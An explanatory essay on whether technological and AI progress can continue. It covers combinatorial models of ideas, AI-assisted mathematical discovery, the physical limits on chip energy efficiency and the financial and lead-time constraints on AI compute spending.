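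The model also leaves much of growth unexplained. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, found that an earlier version of the model could match the share of resources that America spends on research only if industrial research accounted for 10% to 20% of productivity growth.

### Why combinations could keep progress steady

Charles Jones (2022) combined the two models in *Recipes and Economic Growth*. He assumed that ideas are random draws, as in Kortum's model, and that each draw is a combination of existing ingredients, as in Weitzman's. If every ingredient can be either in or out of a recipe, N ingredients make 2^N recipes.

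If the quality of recipes follows an exponential distribution, the quality of the best of the 2^N recipes that N ingredients can make is proportional to ln(2^N), or about 0.69 × N. It therefore grows linearly with the number of ingredients, while the number of recipes grows exponentially. For example, doubling the ingredients from 20 to 40 squares the number of recipes, from about a million to about a trillion, and doubles the quality of the best one, from about 13.9 to 27.7. If researchers explore 2% more ingredients each year, technology also improves by 2% a year, even though good recipes keep getting rarer.

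This result doesn't hold for every distribution. With a normal distribution, technology would improve by only 1% a year. With a lognormal one, which has a thicker tail, growth would keep speeding up. With a Gompertz distribution, which has a thinner tail, even a combinatorial explosion would improve technology by only a constant amount each year. Jones's assumption is weaker than Kortum's, but it is hard to know whether it is true because nobody can observe the quality of inventions that don't exist yet.

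Assuming that the distribution never changes may also seem odd, since nobody could have invented the smartphone in 1850. In a 2021 draft of the paper, Jones replies that the recipe for the smartphone always existed, but researchers first had to explore other ingredients, such as radio and semiconductors.

Patent counts provide a partial test of the two models. Kortum's predicts that the number of valuable new ideas stays constant from year to year, while Jones's predicts that it grows exponentially. In Jones's model the tail is thinner, so each idea is a smaller improvement and steady progress takes more of them. The number of patents has grown greatly since Kortum wrote. Jones calculates that in Kortum's model this would have made the economy grow eight times as fast, which didn't happen.

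Legal changes have also made patents easier to get, so Jones looked at a separate count of "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The number per year rose more than twentyfold over the 20th century. This growth fits his model better than Kortum's, though the count hardly changed between 1950 and 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002. Jones acknowledges there is no solid measure of innovation.

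Even if Jones is right, an unlimited supply of recipes wouldn't sustain progress without a growing number of researchers. In his model, the number of ingredients grows exponentially only because the number of researchers does. In the simplest version, a fixed number of researchers would explore the same number of new ingredients each year, and the growth rate would gradually fall towards zero, even though there would still be things to invent.

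### The cost of testing

When the economist Paul Romer presented calculations of this kind at a seminar, his colleague George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". Jones's model already allows for that, because nearly all recipes in it are far worse than the best one. Finding the good recipes is the more serious problem. Going from 40 ingredients to 41 adds about a trillion recipes, and Jones assumes that researchers can evaluate them all.

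If every test took some time or money, the number of tests could grow only as fast as the resources for them. That growth is exponential at best, and progress slows when the number of draws from a thin-tailed distribution grows only exponentially. Weitzman gets steady growth with tests that use resources only because he assumes that a constant share of combinations will work. Clancy notes this conflict between the two models and suspects that the resources needed for searching will matter more in the end.

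Jones replies that researchers can discard most bad ideas without testing them. Chess grandmasters often find the best move without considering most of the possible ones. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that useless combinations never enter an inventor's mind. Research teams have also grown, which may help them judge more complicated recipes.

This reply is stronger for some fields than for others. A chess player finds out within hours whether a plan worked and can learn from thousands of games. A chemist can rule out many molecules at a glance, but may need years of trials to learn whether one of the rest is safe.

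AI could make searching much easier. The economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, whose work Clancy describes, think this will help only for a while. No computer could examine every combination of just 266 ingredients, because there are about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe, but a good search doesn't have to be exhaustive. The board game Go has far more possible positions than that, and in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became better than any human player after looking at a tiny fraction of them. This was possible because a computer needs very little time or computing power to play a game of Go to the end and determine who won.

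Progress may be slow because there is little left to find or because too few people are looking. In the first case, additional researchers will mostly repeat what others have done, while in the second they will make new discoveries nearly in proportion to their number. The two cases are difficult to tell apart when the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. A sudden, very large increase in research effort would make them much easier to distinguish.

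### Mathematics in 2026

In 2026, AI increased the amount and quality of search available in mathematics. Within months, it proved many results that had been open for years or decades, including one of the Millennium Prize problems in September. These theorems had been provable all along, so progress, at least in mathematics, seems to have been limited more by a shortage of people able to search for proofs than by a shortage of results to find.

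Slow progress by experts is weak evidence that their field is nearly exhausted. Only a few specialists can work on a typical open problem, and they can't spend ten years on every approach that might fail, partly because failure could ruin their careers. An AI system can try many such approaches at once and abandon the bad ones.

However, mathematics is an unusually favourable case because proofs are easy to check. A program such as Lean can verify every step of a formal proof without materials, patients or a laboratory. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) model an AI system that generates possible discoveries, checks them, and retrains on those that pass. As the system uses up the easy discoveries, correct new results become rarer among its guesses, so even a small error rate in checking becomes a serious problem.

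Suppose the checker accepts every correct result and one in a thousand wrong ones. If 1% of the candidates are correct and new and the rest are wrong, about 9% of the accepted results will be false. If only 0.01% are correct and new, about 91% of the accepted results will be false, and the system would then train mostly on its own mistakes. Mathematics largely avoids this problem because a proof checker almost never accepts a false proof, but fields that rely on noisy experiments don't.

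The results of 2026 also came from a backlog. Suppose mathematicians had accumulated 1,000 open problems that current AI could solve, and added 20 more each year. If AI solved 500 a year, it would finish the backlog in just over two years. After that it could solve only 20 a year, even though it was just as good at mathematics. Whether progress slows like this depends on how many worthwhile new questions the new proofs raise. If Weitzman is right, there should be many, because every new technique can be combined with all the old ones. A few months of results can't show how quickly the backlog will refill.

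### What each further discovery costs

Avestimehr and colleagues also calculate how the number of attempts needed rises with the number of discoveries. They assume that some results are much easier to find than others, and that the chance of generating the j-th easiest one is proportional to j^(−α), with α greater than 1. After E attempts, the system will probably have found every result with a chance above about 1/E. There are about E^(1/α) such results, so finding D different results takes a number of attempts proportional to D^α.

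If α is 2, finding twice as many results takes four times as much compute, and the thousandth result takes ten times as much as the hundredth. If α is 1.2, finding twice as many takes 2.3 times as much compute, and the thousandth result takes about 1.6 times as much as the hundredth. The researchers derived this law from their assumptions and did not estimate α for mathematics or any other field.

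The law is compatible with a burst of discoveries like the one in 2026. If α is 2 and the amount of search rises a hundredfold, the system finds ten times as many results, but each further one takes ten times as much search as before. A year of many discoveries is therefore poor evidence that they will stay easy to make. To measure how fast the difficulty is rising, researchers would need to know how much compute AI companies use for each new result, including failed attempts.

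Discoveries also don't have to slow down just because each one takes more compute than the last. With an α of 2, if compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the total number of discoveries would still grow by about 58% a year. If compute stayed constant, the system would need four years to find twice as many results as it found in the first year.

The range of results an AI system can generate may also limit the supply. In the model, AI can never find a result that it has no chance of generating, however long it searches. Retraining can make this worse, because repeatedly rewarding a system's early successes may lead it to produce more and more variations on them. Avestimehr and colleagues show that keeping the system tied to its original, broader distribution prevents this narrowing, but doesn't let it generate results that were already out of reach. People could help by suggesting new directions,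 and better AI systems might find results that earlier ones could not.

### Unlimited designs with limited benefits

There can be a limit to how good a design can be, even if the number of possible designs is unlimited. If quality is uniformly distributed between zero and some maximum, for example, the best of the first thousand draws will typically be within about 0.1% of the maximum, and the next billion draws can gain only that last 0.1%. Neither a combinatorial explosion of recipes nor an unlimited number of AI researchers would raise the maximum.

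Many quantities that matter in practice have upper limits. A solar panel that turns 25% of sunlight into electricity can become at most four times as efficient, however many materials engineers invent. Computation also has physical limits, though these may be much further away. The best drugs for hepatitis C cure more than 95% of patients, so chemists could design millions of new molecules for the disease without raising that rate much. In such cases, the remaining technical opportunities are to make the product cheaper or solve a different problem.

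## How much further computer chips can improve

Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, which limits how efficient computation can become. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, uses roughly half a million times that minimum per operation. Conventional chips will probably stop improving long before they reach the limit, perhaps around 2040 if their efficiency keeps rising at its recent rate. Further progress would then depend on other kinds of chip, most of which have so far worked only on a small scale.

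### From Moore's law to AI chips

Moore's law began as an observation about cost. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, noted that putting more components on a chip made each component cheaper, up to the point where too many chips came out faulty. The number that gave the lowest cost per component was then about 50, and it had been doubling every year. He predicted it would reach 65,000 by 1975 by extending a line through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years and expected the trend to reach its limits around 1985, as WikiChip reports, but it lasted longer.

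For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues explained why in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974). If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ (kappa) and lower its voltage by the same factor, the current also falls by κ. Power is voltage times current, so it falls by κ². The area also falls by κ², so the power per square millimetre stays the same. The transistor switches κ times as fast. With a κ of 1.4, a typical step between generations, a chip of the same size could hold twice as many transistors and run 1.4 times as fast on the same power.

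This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, ended in the mid-2000s because voltages could not keep falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. To run it at a lower voltage, engineers have to lower the threshold voltage at which it turns on, and at room temperature, lowering that threshold by 60 millivolts can increase the leakage as much as tenfold. If they shrink the transistor without lowering the operating voltage, the energy used per switch falls only by a factor of κ. With κ² as many transistors switching κ times as often, the power per square millimetre rises by a factor of κ², so it doubles with each generation.

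Air cooling can remove only about 130 watts from a chip, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). Single-processor speed grew by more than 50% a year for 16 years, but then its growth slowed sharply.

Engineers solved an earlier heat problem in the 1980s by moving to CMOS, a type of circuit that was slower than the alternatives but used almost no power except while switching. That cut power use more than 30-fold, and CMOS is still the standard. From 2004, chipmakers put several processors, or cores, on each chip instead of making one faster (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2013, *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era*). The National Research Council expected this approach to run into power limits within a few years too, and recommended chips designed for particular tasks.

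Graphics processors became the most important of these. They do the same operation on many numbers at once, so they use less energy on controlling each step. Designers later adapted them to AI by adding circuits for multiplying matrices and using shorter numbers. The energy needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length in bits, so halving the length cuts the energy to about a quarter. But some AI chips already use 4-bit numbers, which leaves little or no room to shorten them further, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

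Transistors have also changed shape. In the 2010s, chipmakers wrapped the gate, the part that turns the current on and off, around three sides of the channel that carries the current. This reduced leakage by orders of magnitude. In the newest designs, the gate surrounds the channel completely. Next, chipmakers plan to stack the two types of transistor in a CMOS circuit one on top of the other.

### How fast chips are improving now

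TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, began mass production of its "2-nanometre" generation in late 2025. The name does not refer to any length on the chip. In the previous "3-nanometre" generation, neighbouring gates are about 48 nanometres apart. The length in each name is about 0.7 times the previous one, because a transistor 0.7 times as long and wide takes up half the area. Chipmakers kept this naming pattern after transistors had stopped shrinking so fast. TSMC says its A14 generation, which it plans to produce from 2028, will be only about 20% denser than the 2-nanometre one.

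The number of transistors per chip has nevertheless kept up with Moore's law. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors on one piece of silicon, and Rubin, which the company presented in January 2026, has 336 billion on two. The total more than quadrupled in about four years, while the number on each piece only doubled. Moore suggested in 1965 that building large systems from smaller, separately packaged parts might be cheaper.

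On-chip memory has improved much less. TSMC's basic memory cell took up 0.021 square micrometres in its 5-nanometre generation of 2020 and was the same size in the main version of its 3-nanometre generation three years later.

| Measure | Recent growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per Nvidia chip | 43% | 1.9 years |
| Transistors per piece of silicon | 20% | 3.7 years |
| On-chip memory per unit of area | Less than 5% | More than 14 years |
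| Performance per dollar | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Operations per joule | 34% to 40% | 2.1 to 2.4 years |

The 90% interval for growth in performance per dollar is 36% to 66% a year. Epoch AI measures performance by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so that using shorter numbers does not inflate the result. Adjusted for inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, but it delivers about 200 times the performance.

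Prices also depend on profit margins. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e offers more than three times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB200, partly because Epoch uses what Google pays to have the TPU made but what customers pay Nvidia for the GB200. Competition could therefore make computing cheaper even if chips stopped improving, but there is a limit to how far margins can fall.

Energy efficiency has fewer such complications. Rahman (2024) found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the efficiency of leading chips doubles about every two years. Pilz and colleagues found that the efficiency of whole AI supercomputers grew 34% a year, nearly all of it from better chips. The H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, or about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation.

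### Roadmaps and the cost of making chips

The industry does not expect transistors to get much smaller. Its 2022 International Roadmap for Devices and Systems projects that the distance between gates will fall from 48 nanometres to only 38 by 2037. If transistors shrink by the same proportion in the other direction, about 1.6 times as many will fit into the same area, which is less than one doubling in 15 years. Chipmakers would have to get most further gains in density by stacking transistors.

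Goals for energy efficiency are more ambitious. A US Department of Energy roadmap sets goals of a 100-fold improvement in ten years and a 1,000-fold improvement in twenty. The first requires efficiency to grow by 58% a year, much faster than the recent rate. The second requires average growth of 41% a year, which is about the recent rate but would have to continue for two decades.

Smaller transistors are also more expensive to develop and make. Chipmakers print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. These cost around $200 million each, and the latest version costs nearly twice as much. A leading-edge factory costs about $20 billion. The industry can pay for this, and for a growing number of researchers, because its sales keep rising. If sales stopped growing, chipmakers might be unable to afford a new generation of chips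 even if it were still physically possible to make.

### Wires and memory

Better transistors alone will not make chips much more efficient. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) estimates that transistors and wires each account for up to half of the energy a chip uses. If half goes to the wires, transistors that used no energy would only double the chip's efficiency. Wires also benefit less from shrinking. Dennard and colleagues pointed out that making a wire shorter and thinner increases its resistance, so signals take as long to travel along it as before, while the transistors get faster.

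Fetching data from separate memory chips takes far more energy than computing with it. An operation on a 16-bit number takes about 0.15 picojoules in the arithmetic circuit, while fetching the number takes about 80 picojoules (5 per bit), over 500 times as much. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that access to these chips takes about 100 times as much energy as access to on-chip memory, and that memory bandwidth has grown far more slowly than computing speed.

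AI chips fetch data from memory less often by using each piece many times. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. If it does that many with every byte, fetching data uses about 0.13 picojoules per operation. Even if nothing else on the chip used energy, it would be only about five times as efficient as it is now. Going further requires chips that reuse data more often or memory that takes less energy to reach. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) lists wider memory connections and memory closer to the processor among the trends of the next two to five years.

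### An estimate for conventional chips

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient conventional chips could become. They added the energy that transistors use in one operation to the energy that the wires use:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy of one transistor switch and N is the number of switches per operation. They assumed that every switch also charges one wire of length L to voltage V. C is the wire's capacitance per metre, which is the charge each metre needs per volt. They gave each quantity a range of values that the best possible chip might have.

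| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules | 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches per operation (N) | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre (C) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ farads | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| Wire length per switch (L) | 12.5 nanometres | 190 nanometres |
| Voltage (V) | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

At the geometric midpoint of every range, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations of values from the ranges, which gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assumed that 16-bit operations take 16 times as much energy, which gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the efficiency of an H100. The uncertainty is large, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of five in either direction.

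The estimate depends heavily on how far the voltage can fall. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts, and the energy used by wires is proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering it to 0.2 volts would cut that energy 12-fold. Some studies of simple circuits find that energy use is lowest at about 0.2 volts, because below that leakage wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves. But transistors switch more slowly at low voltages, so doing the same work in the same time would take more of them.

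The estimate is optimistic in some ways. For its shortest wires, it assumes transistors only 2.5 nanometres apart, far closer than the 38 nanometres on the industry's roadmap for 2037. It also considers mainly the wires inside the arithmetic circuits, leaving out most of the energy used to fetch data from memory. But Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded optical, analogue and reversible computing, as well as designs that compute inside the memory, so the estimate is not a limit on computers in general.

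Newer work supports the estimate for transistors, but not necessarily the one for whole chips. Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that a transistor needs at least about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules to switch reliably, which is well within Ho and colleagues' range. Using that figure with the midpoints of the other ranges would lower the maximum efficiency by about 40%, a loss of less than one doubling.

However, they also argue that better digital transistors alone can't reduce the energy per operation to between 0.001 and 0.1 picojoules, a range that includes the roughly 0.003 picojoules to which Ho and colleagues' maximum corresponds. The two papers differ because Ho and colleagues assume that wires and circuits improve along with the transistors. If wires and circuits prove too hard to improve, conventional chips may stop well short of a 200-fold gain.

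### Landauer's limit and the remaining headroom

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always produces heat. A bit can be in either of two states, but after a computer erases it, only one is possible. This lowers the bit's entropy, a measure of disorder. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. The minimum heat per erased bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

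Switching one of today's best transistors takes 30 to 50 attojoules (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules), roughly 14,000 times Landauer's minimum. Ordinary digital circuits can't get close to that minimum because random thermal motion would cause too many errors. Reliable switching takes at least about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules, so the energy per switch can fall only by a factor of about 100.

To apply Landauer's limit to whole operations, we need to know how many bits each one erases. At the low end of Ho and colleagues' range, a 4-bit operation takes 30 switches, so a 16-bit one takes 480. If each switch erases one bit, the minimum energy is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation, roughly 500,000 times less than an H100 uses.

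Conventional chips can improve by another factor of 207, which is 7.7 doublings (log₂ 207). If they improve by 40% a year, each doubling takes just over two years.

| Limit | Headroom above an H100 | Doublings | Years at 40% a year | Years at 34% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional chips, one standard deviation below the central estimate | 41 | 5.4 | 11 | 13 |
| Conventional chips, central estimate | 207 | 7.7 | 16 | 18 |
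| Conventional chips, one standard deviation above | 1,040 | 10 | 21 | 24 |
| Landauer's limit | 500,000 | 19 | 39 | 45 |

Counting from 2022, conventional chips would reach the central estimate between 2038 and 2040 and Landauer's limit in the 2060s, but progress would probably slow before then, following an S-curve. The Department of Energy's 1,000-fold goal is about five times the central estimate, so meeting it would probably take a different kind of chip.

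A 207-fold gain is large for chips, but AI training compute has grown 4.8-fold a year, and at that rate it rises 207-fold in under three and a half years. Most of the growth in training compute would have to come from buying and powering more chips.

The energy limit also constrains performance per dollar. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 that cost $30,000 in 2023 uses about $3,000 worth of electricity over five years. Even if chips became free, a dollar would buy only 11 times as much computing at the H100's efficiency, and about 2,300 times as much at the central estimate of the maximum efficiency. Performance per dollar would rise 2,300-fold in about 19 years if it grew 49% a year. Since chips will never be free, the current trend has to slow before the early 2040s unless electricity gets much cheaper or a new kind of chip replaces the current one.

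### Ways around the limits

Better software can make computers faster without new physics. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argue in *There's plenty of room at the Top* that, as transistors stop shrinking, speed gains should come from software, algorithms and specialised hardware instead. Their example is a four-line Python program that multiplies matrices. Rewriting it in C made it 47 times as fast, and adapting it fully to the processor made it 62,806 times as fast as the original (Mytton, *Paper notes*).

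AI developers can't expect a similar gain, because they already use highly optimised code for this kind of calculation. The example mostly shows how wasteful ordinary software is. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, by Leiserson and colleagues, predicts that such gains will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

Three-dimensional chips are the furthest along of the hardware options. AI chips already use stacks of memory chips, and makers of flash memory build more than 200 layers of cells on top of each other. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) also describes ways of stacking processors, which would shorten the wires between them. But stacking makes it harder to remove heat. Moore expected integrated circuits to stay cool partly because they were flat, so every component was close to a surface. Ten layers of busy processors would produce nearly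 ten times as much heat in the same area. This is less of a problem for flash memory, because most of its cells are idle at any given time.

Companies such as Groq and Cerebras already sell AI chips that save much of the energy used to fetch data by storing it on the processor itself. This makes the chips faster but limits their memory capacity. Because on-chip memory cells are hardly shrinking, a large model needs many such chips or, in Cerebras's case, very large ones.

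Analogue computing could save more energy. An analogue circuit can represent numbers as amounts of electric charge and add them by combining the charges. These circuits make small errors, but AI models can tolerate them. Mamaluy and colleagues describe a design with two transistors and one capacitor that replaces the thousands of switches in a digital multiplication with a handful of charge transfers. They estimate it would use 0.001 to 0.1 picojoules per operation, which is 7 to 700 times less than an H100. However, this estimate covers only the basic circuit, and a working computer would also need memory, wiring and a way to convert the results back into digital form. The design also requires new transistors, which the researchers propose to develop using computer simulations.

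Optical links between chips are already on the market, but computing with light is less advanced. In 2025 the company Lightmatter ran ordinary AI models on an optical processor that did about 65 trillion operations a second on roughly 80 watts. This is about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, little more than half the efficiency of an H100. The demonstration showed that optical processors can run these models, but not that they save energy. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2020) cautioned that optical chips and carbon nanotubes might take a while to mature.

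Only reversible computing could get past Landauer's limit. The limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any could in principle use less energy. It would recover most of the energy from each step and reuse it. In MIRI's *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), DeBenedictis, an engineer, said he knew of nobody with funding to work on reversible computing. The startup Vaire has since built a test chip that recovers some of its energy, but nobody has built a reversible processor that competes with ordinary ones.

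Reversible chips also have to run slowly, because the energy they lose in each step is roughly proportional to their speed. Running them at a tenth of the speed would save up to 90% of the energy but take ten times as many chips to do the same work. At the H100's 2023 price, a company would have to spend another $270,000 on chips to save $2,700 on electricity. Reversible computing would make economic sense only if chips became far cheaper relative to the electricity they use.

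## Whether money, power and data for AI can keep growing

Better chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in training compute. The rest comes from AI companies using more chips and running them for longer. So further growth also depends on money, electricity, chip factories and suitable training data.

### More chips, better chips and longer runs

Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors:

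| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More chips per run | × 1.69 | 40% |
| Longer runs | × 1.53 | 33% |
| Better chips | × 1.41 | 27% |

The factors multiply, so their shares are calculated from their logarithms. Together, the factors give 3.6-fold growth a year, slightly less than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly, because the data for each factor cover a different set of models.

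Longer training runs will soon stop contributing to growth in training compute. A company that wants to finish a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait for better algorithms and chips. Suppose the computing that a dollar buys, adjusted for better algorithms, grows at a continuous rate g. The adjusted computing that a run of T years achieves is then proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is highest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.4, and the best length is about 8.6 months. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

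Faster research would lower this limit. If AI helped researchers improve algorithms tenfold a year, the best length would be less than five months.

Once training runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow about 2.7-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold. If companies also stopped adding chips, it would grow only 1.4-fold a year, or about 1,000-fold over twenty years.

The largest known training runs may already be growing more slowly. Our World in Data reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute of any model, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is less than twice the figure for Grok 4, released 14 months earlier. Growth of fivefold a year would have multiplied it by more than six. However, about half of the notable models in the data have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so some runs may have been larger.

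### How long spending can grow

The number of chips depends mostly on how much companies can spend. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used computing hardware worth about $15 billion, and that the hardware's total value was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would be worth $1 trillion around 2030, and a little over eleven years after the estimate its value would exceed the world's current annual output of roughly $110 trillion.

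Spending has since grown even faster. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending grows about threefold a year. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling every year, it would match today's world output in less than six years.

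Companies can pay for compute by borrowing or selling shares for a while, but eventually revenue from customers has to cover it. Compute costs rose to 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). If that share stays the same, spending on compute can grow only as fast as revenue.

If a company buys $1 trillion of hardware that lasts five years, the hardware costs it $200 billion a year. For that to be 58% of its revenue, the company needs about $345 billion in revenue a year. That is five times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, but Amazon and Walmart already take in more. Buying $10 trillion of hardware would require $3.4 trillion in annual revenue, or 3% of today's world output, and buying $100 trillion would require 31%. Revenue could plausibly pay for $1 trillion of hardware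 and perhaps $10 trillion, but $100 trillion would require AI to make the world economy much larger.

So far, revenue has grown fast enough. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, found that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. If this revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal the world economy in about six years. They use this extrapolation, which they don't consider a reasonable forecast, to argue that either growth will slow within six years or AI will have reshaped the entire economy. The 2026 surge might also be a one-off effect of coding agents. OpenAI's revenue similarly rose more than tenfold after it launched ChatGPT, then only threefold the next year.

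The two companies' revenues have since diverged. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year to $17 billion. Its net loss was $23.3 billion. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal, puts Anthropic's operating losses over its whole history below $13.5 billion, so much of the net loss must have come from outside its ordinary business. The same article reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% less than the company had hoped.

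Two flat months don't prove that OpenAI's growth has ended. But the company expects to spend about $750 billion on compute by 2030, according to 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, a Chinese article based on reporting by The Information. Revenue of $50 billion a year would cover less than a third of that.

Most of the money for data centres comes from larger companies. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. TrendForce, a research firm cited in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, forecasts that nine large American and Chinese cloud companies will invest $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, 60% more than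 in 2026. If their investment kept growing by 60% a year, it would reach a tenth of today's world output by about 2032.

### Lead times

Epoch AI expects growth to slow well before companies reach these limits, because bigger projects take longer. The argument starts from uncertainty about profits. Nobody knows what a thousand times as much compute would earn, so investors prefer to expand in steps of about tenfold. After each step they wait for the company to build the hardware, train a model and sell it, and then decide whether to pay for the next. Epoch AI estimates how long the building takes at each scale:

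| Investment in compute | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade chip factories | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build new chip factories | 4 to 5 years |

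Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year to the lead time, so investors wait longer at every step to find out whether the last one paid off. Epoch AI calculates that these delays would together postpone a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion in ten years means average growth of 52% a year, instead of 120%.

The estimate has several weaknesses, most of which Epoch AI points out. Investors might learn to predict profits from benchmarks instead of waiting for sales. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Each tenfold increase might add only four months. But Epoch AI may have missed some delays, such as the time needed to train enough workers. The argument also concerns a company's total compute, so a developer could keep increasing the size of its training runs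 fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger share of its chips for them.

Investors have been less cautious than this argument assumes. In November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of data centres when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for the project, and found that lenders had arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue took off. In the largest deal, a separate company borrows $34.5 billion, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The chip designer Broadcom promises to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charge 8.5% interest on the other $4.5 billion, which lacks that promise, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate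 limit on AI compute.

This is good evidence against a slowdown in 2026 but weaker evidence about 2030, because new chip factories become the main constraint only at around $300 billion. Anthropic's commitments suggest slower growth. It told regulators that it had committed to spending over $895 billion, about $448 billion of which falls before the end of 2030. If all $448 billion went on compute, starting from $40 billion a year, it would pay for growth of only about 50% a year. Anthropic can still sign more contracts, and probably will if its revenue keeps rising.

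### Growth after 2030

If spending stops growing, training compute can grow only as fast as computing gets cheaper. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimates how much this would slow growth. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips that could together do 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. If spending keeps rising until 2028, Nesov expects a $140 billion system that can do 1.5 × 10²², about 2,000 times as many. On the same trend, a system for 2030 would cost $770 billion, which Nesov thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become far more useful by then. If spending levels off after 2028 and compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050.

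One commenter objected that chip factories would keep expanding even if investment slowed, because chip designers would have to accept lower profits. They suggested growth by a factor of 1.56 a year, which would bring the date forward to about 2045. Nesov replied that eliminating the avoidable profit margins would save less than three years, and could happen only once.

The estimate may still be too optimistic, since it assumes chips can keep improving until 2050. By the central estimate for conventional chips, a dollar can eventually buy about 2,300 times as much computing as in 2023. If computing per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year, it will have risen about fivefold by 2028, leaving room for a further increase of about 430-fold. A second 2,000-fold increase without higher spending would therefore need a different kind of chip.

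AI progress wouldn't slow as soon as compute growth did, because developers take time to learn how to use the compute they have. Another commenter expected that a sharp slowdown in compute growth by 2029 would not clearly affect progress until 2031 or 2032.

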